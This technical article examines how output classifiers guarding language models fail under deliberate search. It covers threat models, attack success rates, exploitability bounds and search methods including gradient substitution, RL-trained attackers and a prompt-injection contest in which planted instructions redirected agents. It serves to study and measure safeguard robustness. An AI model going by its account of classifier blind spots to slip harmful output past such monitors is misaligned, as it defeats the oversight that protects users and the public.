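# Exploitable blind spots in output classifiers as AI capability grows

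## What output classifiers do and why accurate ones can still be exploited

An output classifier is a trained model that scores the text an AI system produces and blocks or flags it when the score passes a threshold. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, place these classifiers between the model and the user, mainly to stop detailed help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. A good classifier makes few mistakes on ordinary traffic, but few people in that traffic are looking for mistakes, so its error rate there doesn't measure how often it fails when someone is. Much of what researchers know about how classifiers fail under deliberate search comes from image recognition, where they have studied the problem for more than a decade.

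### From text to score to block

Language models write text in tokens, each about as long as a short word. A classifier can score an answer once it is complete or while the model is still writing it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic took the second approach in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They trained a language model to estimate, after every token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. Their system stops the answer once the estimate exceeds a threshold, but the user keeps any text already shown.

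A partial answer is hard to score because an opening such as "first, you would need" can lead to a textbook overview or a working procedure. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) scores a partial answer by the expected harm of its plausible continuations, where a separate judge rates each completed answer from 0 to 1. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) ends generation only after it has detected a minimum number of harmful tokens. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) present *HaloGuard 2.0*, an open classifier with 0.8 billion parameters that halts generation if any single token scores at least 0.975 or if two tokens in a row score at least 0.70. They rejected rules that need a long run of high scores because such rules can never fire on a very short harmful answer. Most test sets contain so few of these answers that missing them barely changes the overall score. Short harmful answers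 are therefore a blind spot for such rules, meaning a kind of input that a classifier systematically misjudges and that an adversary can produce on purpose.

The surrounding application uses the score to determine what happens to the answer. It can cut the answer off, replace the rest with something safe, or let the answer finish and send it for review. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, many requests that its safeguards block go to a less capable model instead.

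Two other safeguards often sit beside an output classifier. An input filter examines the request before the model answers, so it cannot catch an innocent-looking question whose answer goes into operational detail. Refusal training makes the guarded model itself less likely to write harmful text. Developers see a different response from each safeguard. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* separately lists a stop by a streaming classifier, an error from input validation, and a refusal that the model writes as ordinary text. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes its filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour.

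An output classifier can end up screening the prompt more than the output. Most output classifiers also receive the prompt as context, and Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their classifier relied on little else. They assembled 332 prompts, each with one harmful and one harmless answer, and counted how often the classifier blocked only the harmful answer. It did so for 13.9% of the pairs. It blocked both answers in 45.8% of the pairs and neither in 40.4%, and it never blocked only the harmless one. This is the pattern to expect if the score depends on the prompt, which the two answers share. The fault came from the training data, where almost 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the prompt was enough to predict the label.

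### What the threshold trades

Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also blocks more harmless text. *TRACE* (2026), a work on detecting harm in streamed text, defines the false positive rate as the share of harmless outputs that the classifier wrongly blocks. Google's console lets customers choose between catching more harm and blocking less harmless text. The "block few" setting stops answers with a high probability of harm, "block some" stops those rated medium or above, and "block most" stops those rated low or above. In Google's sample output, a score of 0.72 counts as medium and 0.95 as high, so "block few" would allow an answer scoring 0.72 and "block some" would stop it.

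On 12,347 test answers, many deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly blocks 14.3% of the harmless ones and misses 19.5% of the harmful ones. Everyday traffic is much easier to classify. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the share of real traffic refused, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a successor system. These are shares of all traffic, but nearly all traffic is harmless, so they are close to the false positive rates.

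Developers push the false positive rate so low because even a small rate can block far more harmless answers than harmful ones. If 100 answers in a million are harmful, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate blocks about 10,000 harmless answers to catch at most 100 harmful ones, and users notice. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals by its safeguards counted as failures. Fortune (2026) quoted a company spokesperson who warned of more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers. Retraining does not remove the trade-off. When Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe, they halved the false positive rate but lost 17 percentage points of recall, the share of harmful answers caught.

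### Average case and worst case

All the figures so far describe average-case performance, which is how well a system does on inputs drawn from ordinary use or a fixed test set. Worst-case robustness is how well it does on inputs chosen by someone trying to make it fail within a stated budget. Let f(x) be the classifier's verdict on an input x, let y(x) be the correct verdict, and let B(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker can reach. Average-case error is the probability that f(x) ≠ y(x) for an x drawn from normal use. Worst-case error is the probability that B(x) contains at least one x′ with f(x′) ≠ y(x′), however rare such points are within B(x).

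Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network can be accurate on ordinary test images and still fail on slightly altered versions of them. For each image of a handwritten digit, they searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter a network's answer. Two of their networks misclassified about 1.6% of ordinary test images but every image altered this way, though a person would barely notice the changes. Stronger random noise caused no errors, and noise about five times as strong as the targeted changes caused errors on 4% to 5% of images. The researchers called the altered images adversarial examples and wrote of "intrinsic blind spots". They suggested that such images may be so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so finely scattered that one lies close to virtually every test image, much as a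 rational number lies close to every real number.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the usual description of how adversarial examples are made, by applying "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations" to inputs. Theorists still study them in image networks, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a cleaner demonstration without images, in which Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After a million training points, the network made no errors in 10 million samples. But the boundary it had learned was wrong along most of its axes, so some points on the spheres were still misclassified. Ten million samples without an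 error put the average error rate below about three in ten million, with 95% confidence, but they don't show how the network handles worst-case inputs. Go programs far stronger than any human player also have worst-case failures of this kind.

Text classifiers have the same problem. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) appended ten tokens to emails to make a spam detector misjudge them. A spam email is still spam with ten odd tokens at the end. One version of the attack tried random tokens until its search budget ran out. The other chose replacements one token at a time, using the detector's gradients, which show how its output responds to each change in the input. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs judged correctly before an attack that are misjudged after it. This rate is only a lower limit on worst-case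 error, because an attack can miss errors that exist.

### What repeated tries add up to

If a classifier misses 0.5% of harmful outputs and an attacker makes n independent tries, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995^n. That is about 39% for 100 tries, just over 50% for 139, and 99% for 1,000. If the miss rate falls to 0.05%, the attacker needs only about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. Such reductions are also hard to verify. Lenin and colleagues examined 3,107 errors that an intermediate version of their classifier made on public benchmarks and judged 19.4% of them to be mistakes in the benchmarks' labels. If they are right, about 600 of the 12,347 labels are wrong, or nearly 5%, and a test with that much noise cannot establish a miss rate of 0.5%.

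Treating attempts as independent can either overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Misses tend to cluster in particular kinds of content. HaloGuard 2.0 misses 7% of the harmful answers in one benchmark and 30% in another, and its multilingual version misses 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi. In an extreme case, a classifier might catch everything in 199 kinds of harmful answer and nothing in the 200th, for an average miss rate of 0.5%. An attacker who wants one particular kind, picked at random, would have a one in 200 chance of success, and a thousand tries would not improve it. The effect is milder when miss rates differ less sharply, but repeated tries within one kind are still less likely, on average, to succeed at least once than independence would predict. Consistent with this, Anthropic tells developers that sending a refused request to the same model again usually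 brings another refusal.

Clustering helps an attacker who can vary the approach. The first success may take as long as the formula suggests, but similar attempts are then likely to pass as well. A guided search also finds the first success sooner. In the digit experiment, random changes nearly always failed and guided changes always succeeded on the same networks and images, so the average miss rate had almost no bearing on the attacker's chances. The calculation with 0.995 is best read as an estimate for a careless attacker who varies the requests. A determined attacker may do far better, and someone who repeats a single request will probably do worse.

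### Passing the classifier and keeping the content

Output classifiers are harder to attack than image classifiers in two respects. Someone attacking an image classifier can set every pixel directly, and the changes are so small that a picture of a panda remains a picture of a panda. Someone attacking an output classifier has to get the guarded model to write the text by sending it a request, and the text must score below the classifier's threshold while remaining useful. Text garbled enough to evade any classifier is worthless if the reader can't recover the instructions.

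Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts, who cannot check the answers they get, gain significant help with, say, a chemical weapon only if those answers are reliable, cover the great majority of the questions that come up, and are detailed, correct and specific. The researchers' main concern is therefore the universal jailbreak, a single method that gets harmful answers from a protected system across most requests in a category. They measure success by comparing an answer with a list of the details a useful answer would contain, so an answer that passes the classifier but has lost most of those details scores low. An attack success rate that counts every unblocked answer as a success will overstate the danger.

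But the defender's advantage is limited, because harmful and harmless answers on a sensitive subject share most of their vocabulary. A nurse asking about overdose thresholds and a security engineer asking how an exploit works should both get answers. Dangerous answers differ from these in how specific and usable they are, so the classifier has to draw its boundary between similar texts. Even people disagree about where that boundary belongs. Lenin and colleagues traced 18.1% of the errors they examined to differences over policy.

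### Four things that can scale

Whether scale closes blind spots depends on what is scaled. The classifier's size makes little difference to average scores on six English benchmarks. HaloGuard 2.0, with 0.8 billion parameters, has an average F1 score (a measure combining precision and recall, with 100 as perfect) of 83.6, level with two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard that are five and ten times as large. The comparison somewhat favors HaloGuard, since Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on those benchmarks and used its errors there to design further training data. Still, Qwen3Guard's own streaming version scores slightly lower at 8 billion parameters than at 4 billion.

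Training data and training compute are separate factors from model size. Shieldstral, a classifier trained on 54.1 million examples, scores 82.5 on the same benchmarks, while HaloGuard 2.0 used fewer than 600,000 examples. HaloGuard 2.0's largest gain, from 72.8 to 83.6, came after a second round of training on 106,043 answers built around its known failures, so the choice of examples seems to have mattered more than their number. Adversarial training, or training a system on inputs found to make it fail, changes the data and compute used, so results about it don't show the effect of size alone.

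A developer can also use more computation for each decision. HaloGuard 2.0 makes one pass over each token, at 0.37 milliseconds per token when it screens 64 answers at once. Other classifiers write out reasoning before they give a label, and the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* includes a second-stage classifier. Unlike a longer training run, this extra computation adds time to every answer.

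The risk also depends on the capability of the model the classifier screens. A more capable model gives more accurate and complete answers, so each miss is more useful to an attacker. It can also probably follow more elaborate instructions about the form of an answer without losing the content. If the model improves while the classifier stays the same, the risk can therefore increase even if the classifier's miss rate on a fixed test set does not change. Anthropic says it builds its safeguards to match the capabilities of each model, and it describes those on its Fable models as intentionally broad.

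## Stating the claim: attacker, access, budget and success

Nobody can test a claim that an output classifier is robust until the claim specifies an attacker. Security researchers call this specification a threat model, and it covers the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Very few classifiers would fail against an attacker limited to a single plainly worded request, but any classifier would fail if the attacker could rewrite its weights. The threat model for an output classifier has to specify what the attacker can see, what they may change, what budget they have, and what counts as success.

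### What the attacker sees and may change

An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's weights and can calculate how each change to a text would affect its score. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the result, which may be a numerical score or just a cut-off answer. Gray-box access lies in between. In the experiments on Go programs, for example, attackers could run the opposing program's network on any position but could not read its weights. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a no-box level, for attackers with no direct access and no knowledge of the system.

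Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. A classifier's weights are a poor secret by this standard because replacing them takes another training run. A classifier that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands black-box attackers, but the reverse does not hold. A successful white-box attack does not show that an outsider could do the same, since most chatbot users see only whether an answer passes.

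Image research usually limits changes by distance. The altered image x′ must satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D might be the largest change to any pixel, and this exactly defines the set B(x) of allowed alterations. For an output classifier, B(x) is the set of answers that keep the harmful content and that an attacker could get the guarded model to write, and nobody can list that set. Testers therefore limit the requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) allows one prompt and one answer, and excludes attacks that adapt over several turns. A system could do well on this benchmark and fail in a long conversation. Under the rule Carlini and colleagues propose, that failure would not refute a claim about single prompts, although it might show that the claim has little practical use.

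### What the attacker can spend

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists three limits on an attacker: the number of queries, computation and time. The number of accounts is also a limit if the provider closes accounts that trigger many blocks. Money can serve as a common unit for these limits. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the dollar cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search over combinations of known techniques. Where their search found none, they give a statistical lower bound.

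That lower bound applies only to an attacker who searches as they did. They left out methods that query the target repeatedly and adjust to its responses, mainly because of the expense, though they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. An adaptive attack is one designed or trained against the particular defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility", because existing attacks were tuned against earlier defences.

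### What counts as success

The weakest claim of success is that a single harmful answer got through. A universal jailbreak has to work across a category of requests, and researchers set different thresholds for this. Timm and colleagues require success on at least 75% of 72 requests in a domain. To count as a success, an answer must score at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and contain at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an answer counts if it earns at least half the score of an unguarded model's answer, and an attack is high-risk if it succeeds on more than five of eight target questions. *JailMeter* (2026) describes studies with looser criteria, including some that score answers for toxicity and one that only checks for stock refusal phrases.

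The number of tries behind each success matters as much as the quality of the answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The higher score came from picking the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and the lower one from a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two scores don't show which method is better.

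### The attack success rate

Let a(x) be the version of x that the attack produces, chosen from B(x), while f(x) and y(x) are again the classifier's verdict and the correct one. For a set of test inputs,

attack success rate = (number of x with f(x) = y(x) and f(a(x)) ≠ y(x)) ÷ (number of x with f(x) = y(x)).

The formula counts only inputs that the classifier judged correctly before the attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) points out that otherwise a mistake on an attacked input could reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness. Suppose a classifier misses 195 of 1,000 harmful answers with no attack, and an attack gets another 80 past it. The attack success rate is 80 out of 805, or about 10%, but 275 of the 1,000 harmful answers now pass. The attack success rate is the figure needed to study whether scale improves robustness,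 but anyone deciding whether to deploy the classifier also needs the total number of harmful answers that pass.

The attack must also leave the correct verdict unchanged, so that y(a(x)) = y(x). If rewriting a harmful answer removes the steps that made it dangerous, the classifier is right to let it pass. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, the design of two tasks guaranteed that the label stayed the same, and the researchers checked random samples from the other tasks by hand. Labels can also be wrong from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in a published test set. They found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless.

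A classifier that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the false positive rate. For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend a curve showing how ordinary performance changes with the threshold. To compare two classifiers at a single false positive rate, a tester can set each classifier's threshold to meet that rate on the same sample of harmless outputs, then keep the thresholds fixed during the attack. The tester should also describe the sample, because a classifier that rarely blocks ordinary traffic may often block harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

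Finally, the grader that decides which attacks succeeded makes mistakes. If it recognises a share T of real successes and counts a share F of failures as successes, an attack with a true success rate s will have a measured rate of sT + (1 − s)F on average. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have s = 0.5 and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. When Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels on 600 answers, it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those rates held for every attack, one that worked on 75% of requests would have a measured rate of about 58%, below the threshold Timm and colleagues set for a universal jailbreak.

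### Exploitability and why attacks only bound it from below

Game theory has a measure of worst-case performance that does not depend on which attackers a tester happened to try. Fix a strategy π and let the opponent choose the reply that does best against it, known as the best response. Exploitability is the payoff of that reply minus the value of the game, v*, which is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

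e(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v*

Here u(π′, π) is the opponent's expected payoff from playing π′ against π. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of exploitability averaged over the players, in which zero means that nobody can gain by changing strategy. If a win at Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players alternate colours, v* is 1/2. An opponent that wins 90% of its games against a program therefore shows that the program's exploitability is at least 0.4.

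The result from any one opponent is a lower bound on exploitability, because exploitability is the maximum over every possible strategy and the opponent is only one of them. Computing an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible in Go, with its roughly 10^170 decision points. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) trained approximate best responses and tested them on simple poker strategies whose exploitability could be calculated exactly. Against a player that always calls, the trained opponent found 69% of the true exploitability and a search with hand-written poker rules found 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the trained opponent found 99% and the hand-written search 65%. The shortfall thus depends on the method, and in a large game nobody can calculate it. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three opponents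 in different ways and keeps the best result, which it still describes as a lower bound.

Ordinary matches can be an even poorer guide to how much a program can lose. In a small poker game, one of the programs that Timbers and colleagues trained lost 0.72 points a game to a near-optimal opponent. A best response would have won 2.39 points a game from it on average, slightly more than from a player choosing at random.

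The counterpart for a classifier is its worst-case error, and attacks likewise give only a lower bound on it. No game value needs to be subtracted, because a perfect classifier would make no errors as long as the attack preserves the correct verdict. No number of failed attacks establishes an upper bound, because that would take a proof or an exhaustive search.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to exploit a strategy.

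### Three standards from Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) proposes three standards, one of which is based on the resources an attacker needs. The longer 2024 version of the paper gives full definitions and argues that the ideas extend beyond Go.

A program is human-robust if there is no point in its games where a person of ordinary skill could take over for some moves and consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, so the person does not have to foresee the program's mistakes. The standard applies to a stated set of opponents. An output classifier would meet it if attackers could not get any answer past it that a competent reviewer would reliably block. The word "reliably" excludes borderline answers on which reviewers disagree. The reviewer's expertise also matters.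 A general moderator might pass a chemical procedure that a chemist would block, so a classifier no better than the moderator would still be exploitable.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the program in a stated share of games while using no more computation per move than the program. Researchers can only bound it from above, since they cannot try every training method. They often express it as a fraction of the computation that went into the program. For an output classifier, the equivalent is the least computation or human effort needed to find an attack that meets the success criterion at a fixed false positive rate. Each successful attack gives an upper bound on that amount. The computation used by an automated search can sensibly be compared with the computation spent training the classifier, but human effort has to be measured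 in hours or money.

Inference-compute robustness is the rate at which a program's results against an adversary improve as it uses more computation per move. The baseline is how quickly the program improves against a copy of itself with a fixed budget. For a classifier, the corresponding measure is how fast the attack success rate falls as the classifier uses more computation per answer, with the threshold reset each time to keep the false positive rate constant. A classifier can't play against a copy of itself, so a tester could instead compare this fall with the classifier's improvement on ordinary test answers. A system can do well by this standard and badly by the others. For example, some retrained Go programs used extra search effectively against adversaries that had taken little compute to train and that an amateur could have beaten.

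### What a clean result proves

Suppose a tester makes n independent tries and none succeeds. If each try has probability p of success, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. For 300 tries, the limit is about 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 tries with no success.

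Even a correct limit on the success rate may offer little protection against repeated tries. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent tries has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once if the success rate per try is about 0.005%, and a tester would need about 58,000 tries without a success to establish a rate that low. The limit also applies only to the attacker in the test, with the same method, access and mix of requests.

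The tries must also be independent. If one expert makes 300 probes and learns from each reply, the probes are not independent, and Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial. A single failed campaign only puts an upper bound of 95% on the success rate of similar campaigns, and five separate failures lower the bound to about 45%. Failed campaigns are more informative if the tester knows how often the same procedure finds real weaknesses. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of nine when it fails. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, the factor is only 1.5. For a classifier, a tester could estimate the success rate against unsafe systems by running the campaign on versions with known blind spots.

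Similar prompts weaken a result in much the same way. If a test has 25 variants of each prompt and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4. Three hundred tries without a successful attack then count as about 88, and the upper limit on the attack success rate rises to roughly 3%.

When some tries succeed, testers report an interval of rates compatible with the data. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson method, which Tseng and colleagues use, guarantees at least that coverage but tends to give wider intervals. Howe and colleagues and Timm and colleagues use the Wilson method, an approximation that performs well in small samples. In Kaur's example, a model gave harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. These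 intervals account for chance variation in the sample, but not for the possibility that a better attack exists.

They also assume that the tester did not choose the analysis after seeing the results. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in a run of 300 tests. A tester who makes ten such runs and publishes only the best has about a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures. Kaur therefore recommends registering the harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. Studies of how robustness changes with scale should do the same. The registration should leave the attacker's method open within the agreed access and budget, because an adaptive attacker has to respond to what they find. A registered claim might be that the classifier blocks no more than 0.1% of harmless traffic, and that no attacker who sees only block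 or pass, sends at most 10,000 requests and works for 100 hours will find a method that gets answers with half the listed details on 75% of requests in a category.

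## Methods of searching for blind spots and what each one misses

Every search method misses some kinds of failure, so a search that finds nothing means little until the reader knows which method the tester used. To compare the methods, suppose a classifier reads the next sentence of a story and is meant to block it if a character gets hurt. It scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.5 or above. It catches injuries that the sentence names but misses many that a reader has to infer, as in "He would never need a left glove again." The tester is looking for failures and doesn't know about this blind spot.

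The toy is a simplified version of a research classifier that Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* to screen a language model that continues stories. They chose injuries because people can recognise them without special training. All the methods below except consistency checks need a person or a program to confirm that someone in the sentence gets hurt.

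| Method | What the tester needs to see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Verdicts | Labelling many samples for each failure found |
| Gradient-guided substitution | The classifier's weights | A hundred or more passes through the classifier per step |
| Beam search with a language model | Numerical scores | Thousands of scored candidates |
| Reinforcement learning | Verdicts, preferably scores | A training run with many queries |
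| Quality-diversity search | Numerical scores | Enough candidates to fill a whole grid |
| Human testers | Verdicts, preferably scores | Working time, often tens of minutes per failure |
| Bounties | Verdicts | Prizes, and staff to check claims |
| Consistency checks | Verdicts | Two queries per pair |

### Random variation and guided search

In the simplest search, the tester samples sentences from the story generator, has people label them and counts the injuries that the classifier let through. Ziegler and colleagues did this with 100,033 continuations, of which 2,447 described injuries. Their four classifiers each missed two or three of these. At that injury rate, finding a failure that affects one injury in 1,000 takes about 41,000 labelled sentences on average. This method gives a fair estimate of how often ordinary use produces failures, but it will hardly ever find the glove sentence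 if the generator rarely writes that way.

Gradient-guided token substitution starts from a sentence that the classifier blocks. As in the attack on the spam detector, the tester uses gradients to choose promising replacement tokens, tries them, keeps the best one and repeats until the score falls below 0.5. This tends to find odd words that lower the score. It is much less likely to turn "The saw took off his left hand" into the glove sentence, because nearly every word would have to change at once, and most of the sentences in between make no sense. It can also lower the score by removing the injury from the sentence.

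Gradient search takes a lot of computation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, note that a well-known version for language models takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. They consider current gradient methods for text unreliable because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared how many arithmetic operations different methods needed. Gradient search needed about 400 trillion operations per request to get harmful answers to half of a set of requests from one open model with 7 billion parameters. Rewriting by a second language model needed 39 trillion, and trying ready-made templates needed 23 trillion.

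Beam search with a language model produces more natural text. The tester keeps, say, 20 unfinished sentences and has the model propose ten next words for each. They score all 200 candidates and keep the 20 that best combine a low classifier score with a good chance of going on to describe an injury. A 15-word sentence takes about 3,000 scored candidates. The search drops any sentence that ranks poorly halfway through, even if its ending would have disguised the injury, and the 20 it keeps are often nearly identical. It also cannot find sentences the language model would almost never propose.

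Nasr and colleagues used a related method, a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests changes to a population of candidates. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. They expected several independent runs to do considerably better than one because results varied so much between runs.

### Trained attackers and varied failures

Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write the attacks. The model writes a batch of sentences and earns a reward for each one that describes an injury and gets past the classifier. Training then makes similar sentences more likely. Researchers used the same approach to train an adversary against the Go program KataGo. If none of the early attacks succeed, the model can't learn from the classifier's verdicts alone, so access to its numerical scores helps a great deal.

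A trained attacker is good at proving that a blind spot exists but poor at showing how many there are. Once it has found the glove sentence, it can collect rewards by writing thousands of variations about gloves, shoes and rings. It will also exploit any weakness in the judge that decides whether a sentence describes an injury. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model as an attacker. By 2025, Nasr and colleagues had trained an attacker that succeeded in 98% of cases against a defence made of carefully optimised instructions to the model.

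Quality-diversity search looks for many different failures at once. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used it on TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. He divided the pitch into 160 cells by ball position and kept a separate grid for each program he compared with TiZero. In each round, the search altered a stored game position and estimated how much better the other program would do from there than TiZero. If this gap was larger than the gap for the position already in that cell, the new position replaced it. This produced a map of TiZero's weaknesses across the pitch, including mistakes over the offside rule. Samvelyan then applied the idea to language models under the name Rainbow Teaming.

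For the toy classifier, the rows of the grid might be burns, falls and bites, and the columns might be whether the sentence names the injury, implies it or has another character report it. If the classifier lets through nearly everything in the "implies" column, the tester learns that the blind spot covers implied injuries and has some examples of it. But the tester has to choose the rows and columns in advance. If the classifier also fails on very long sentences and length is not part of the grid, the search may find a few of these failures by accident without showing that length is what they have in common. The grid also keeps only the worst example in each cell, so it doesn't show how common the failures are.

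### Human testers and bounties

Ziegler and colleagues paid contractors to write story openings and continuations on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. When they collected failures for training, contractors could submit text describing an injury if it scored below 0.05. A later version of the page highlighted the words that most influenced the score and listed replacements, ranked by how much they would lower it. These tools cut the time contractors needed per failure from 20 minutes to 13 against the original classifier, and from 44 minutes to 26 against the most heavily retrained version. Time per failure showed a difference between the classifiers that 100,000 random samples had not.

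These times depend on who is searching. The contractors tended to submit borderline cases, especially against the retrained classifiers, while the researchers used the same tools with different tactics and found more blatant injuries. An inventive attacker might therefore find a serious failure in less than the 26-minute average.

A bounty brings in outsiders with methods the tester would not have thought of, and it costs little in prizes if nobody succeeds. But an unclaimed bounty is hard to interpret, because the organiser rarely knows how many skilled people tried or how long they spent, and someone who finds a blind spot may prefer to keep it secret. Claims also need careful checking. Nasr and colleagues held an open contest with more than 500 participants, in which the automatic grader sometimes failed and human judges had to settle appeals.

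The same contest allowed a comparison between people and automated search. The task was to plant instructions in material that an AI agent would read, so that the agent would carry them out. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, while the genetic search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. However, up to several hundred people attempted each scenario, compared with a single run of the search. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search, so a single automated run did about as well as a good individual.

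Other comparisons favour automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports higher success rates for automated attempts on most of the challenges it studied, especially those that reward systematic exploration, though people sometimes did better when a challenge called for a new idea. The comparison counts user sessions, so it may partly reflect the skill of the users who chose to automate. The system in *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) succeeded 78% of the time using only attacks proposed by a language model and 75% using only attacks designed by people, and did better with both. But *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that the field has no standard measure of success, and that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it. Language models have improved greatly since 2025, so these figures probably understate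 what automated search can do now. Automated and human searches find different failures, which is a reason to use both regardless of which succeeds more often.

### Checks that need no correct answer

In a consistency check, the tester changes something that cannot affect the correct verdict, such as a character's name, and compares the verdicts before and after. If they differ, one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. The error rate across all the tested sentences is therefore at least half the share of pairs whose verdicts differ. For example, if the verdicts differ in 10% of pairs, the classifier is wrong on at least 5% of the sentences.

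Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a request with no hostile intent could change a language model's probability of giving a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They did not test output classifiers, which may be less sensitive to rewording.

A consistency check cannot detect an error that the classifier makes every time. If the toy classifier misses the glove sentence whatever the character is called, its verdicts agree and it passes. To catch this error, the tester would have to pair the glove sentence with the plain statement about the saw, which requires some idea of where the blind spot is. Pairs that should get different verdicts catch another kind of error. Paired answers of this kind showed that Lenin and colleagues' early classifier relied on the prompt.

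### Estimating failures too rare to observe

When a search finds no failures, a tester can still estimate how often they occur. The estimate applies only to a stated distribution of inputs, so it does not measure worst-case error.

One approach extrapolates the curve of success rate against number of tries. Let pᵢ be the chance that a new continuation of story opening i gets an injury past the toy classifier. After k independent tries, the expected success rate, meaning the share of openings with at least one failure, is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k. The chance that a given opening has produced no failure falls exponentially with k, but the average of this chance across openings falls more slowly, because openings with a tiny pᵢ usually take many tries to fail. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that for large k the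 negative logarithm of the success rate is proportional to k^(−b) if the density of the pᵢ near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions.

The share of openings that produce a failure depends heavily on how much the pᵢ vary. If every pᵢ were about 1%, 100 tries per opening would produce at least one failure on 63% of openings, and 1,000 tries would do so on practically all of them. If the pᵢ had the same average but followed a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 50, which puts many of them close to zero, the figures would be 42% and 78%.

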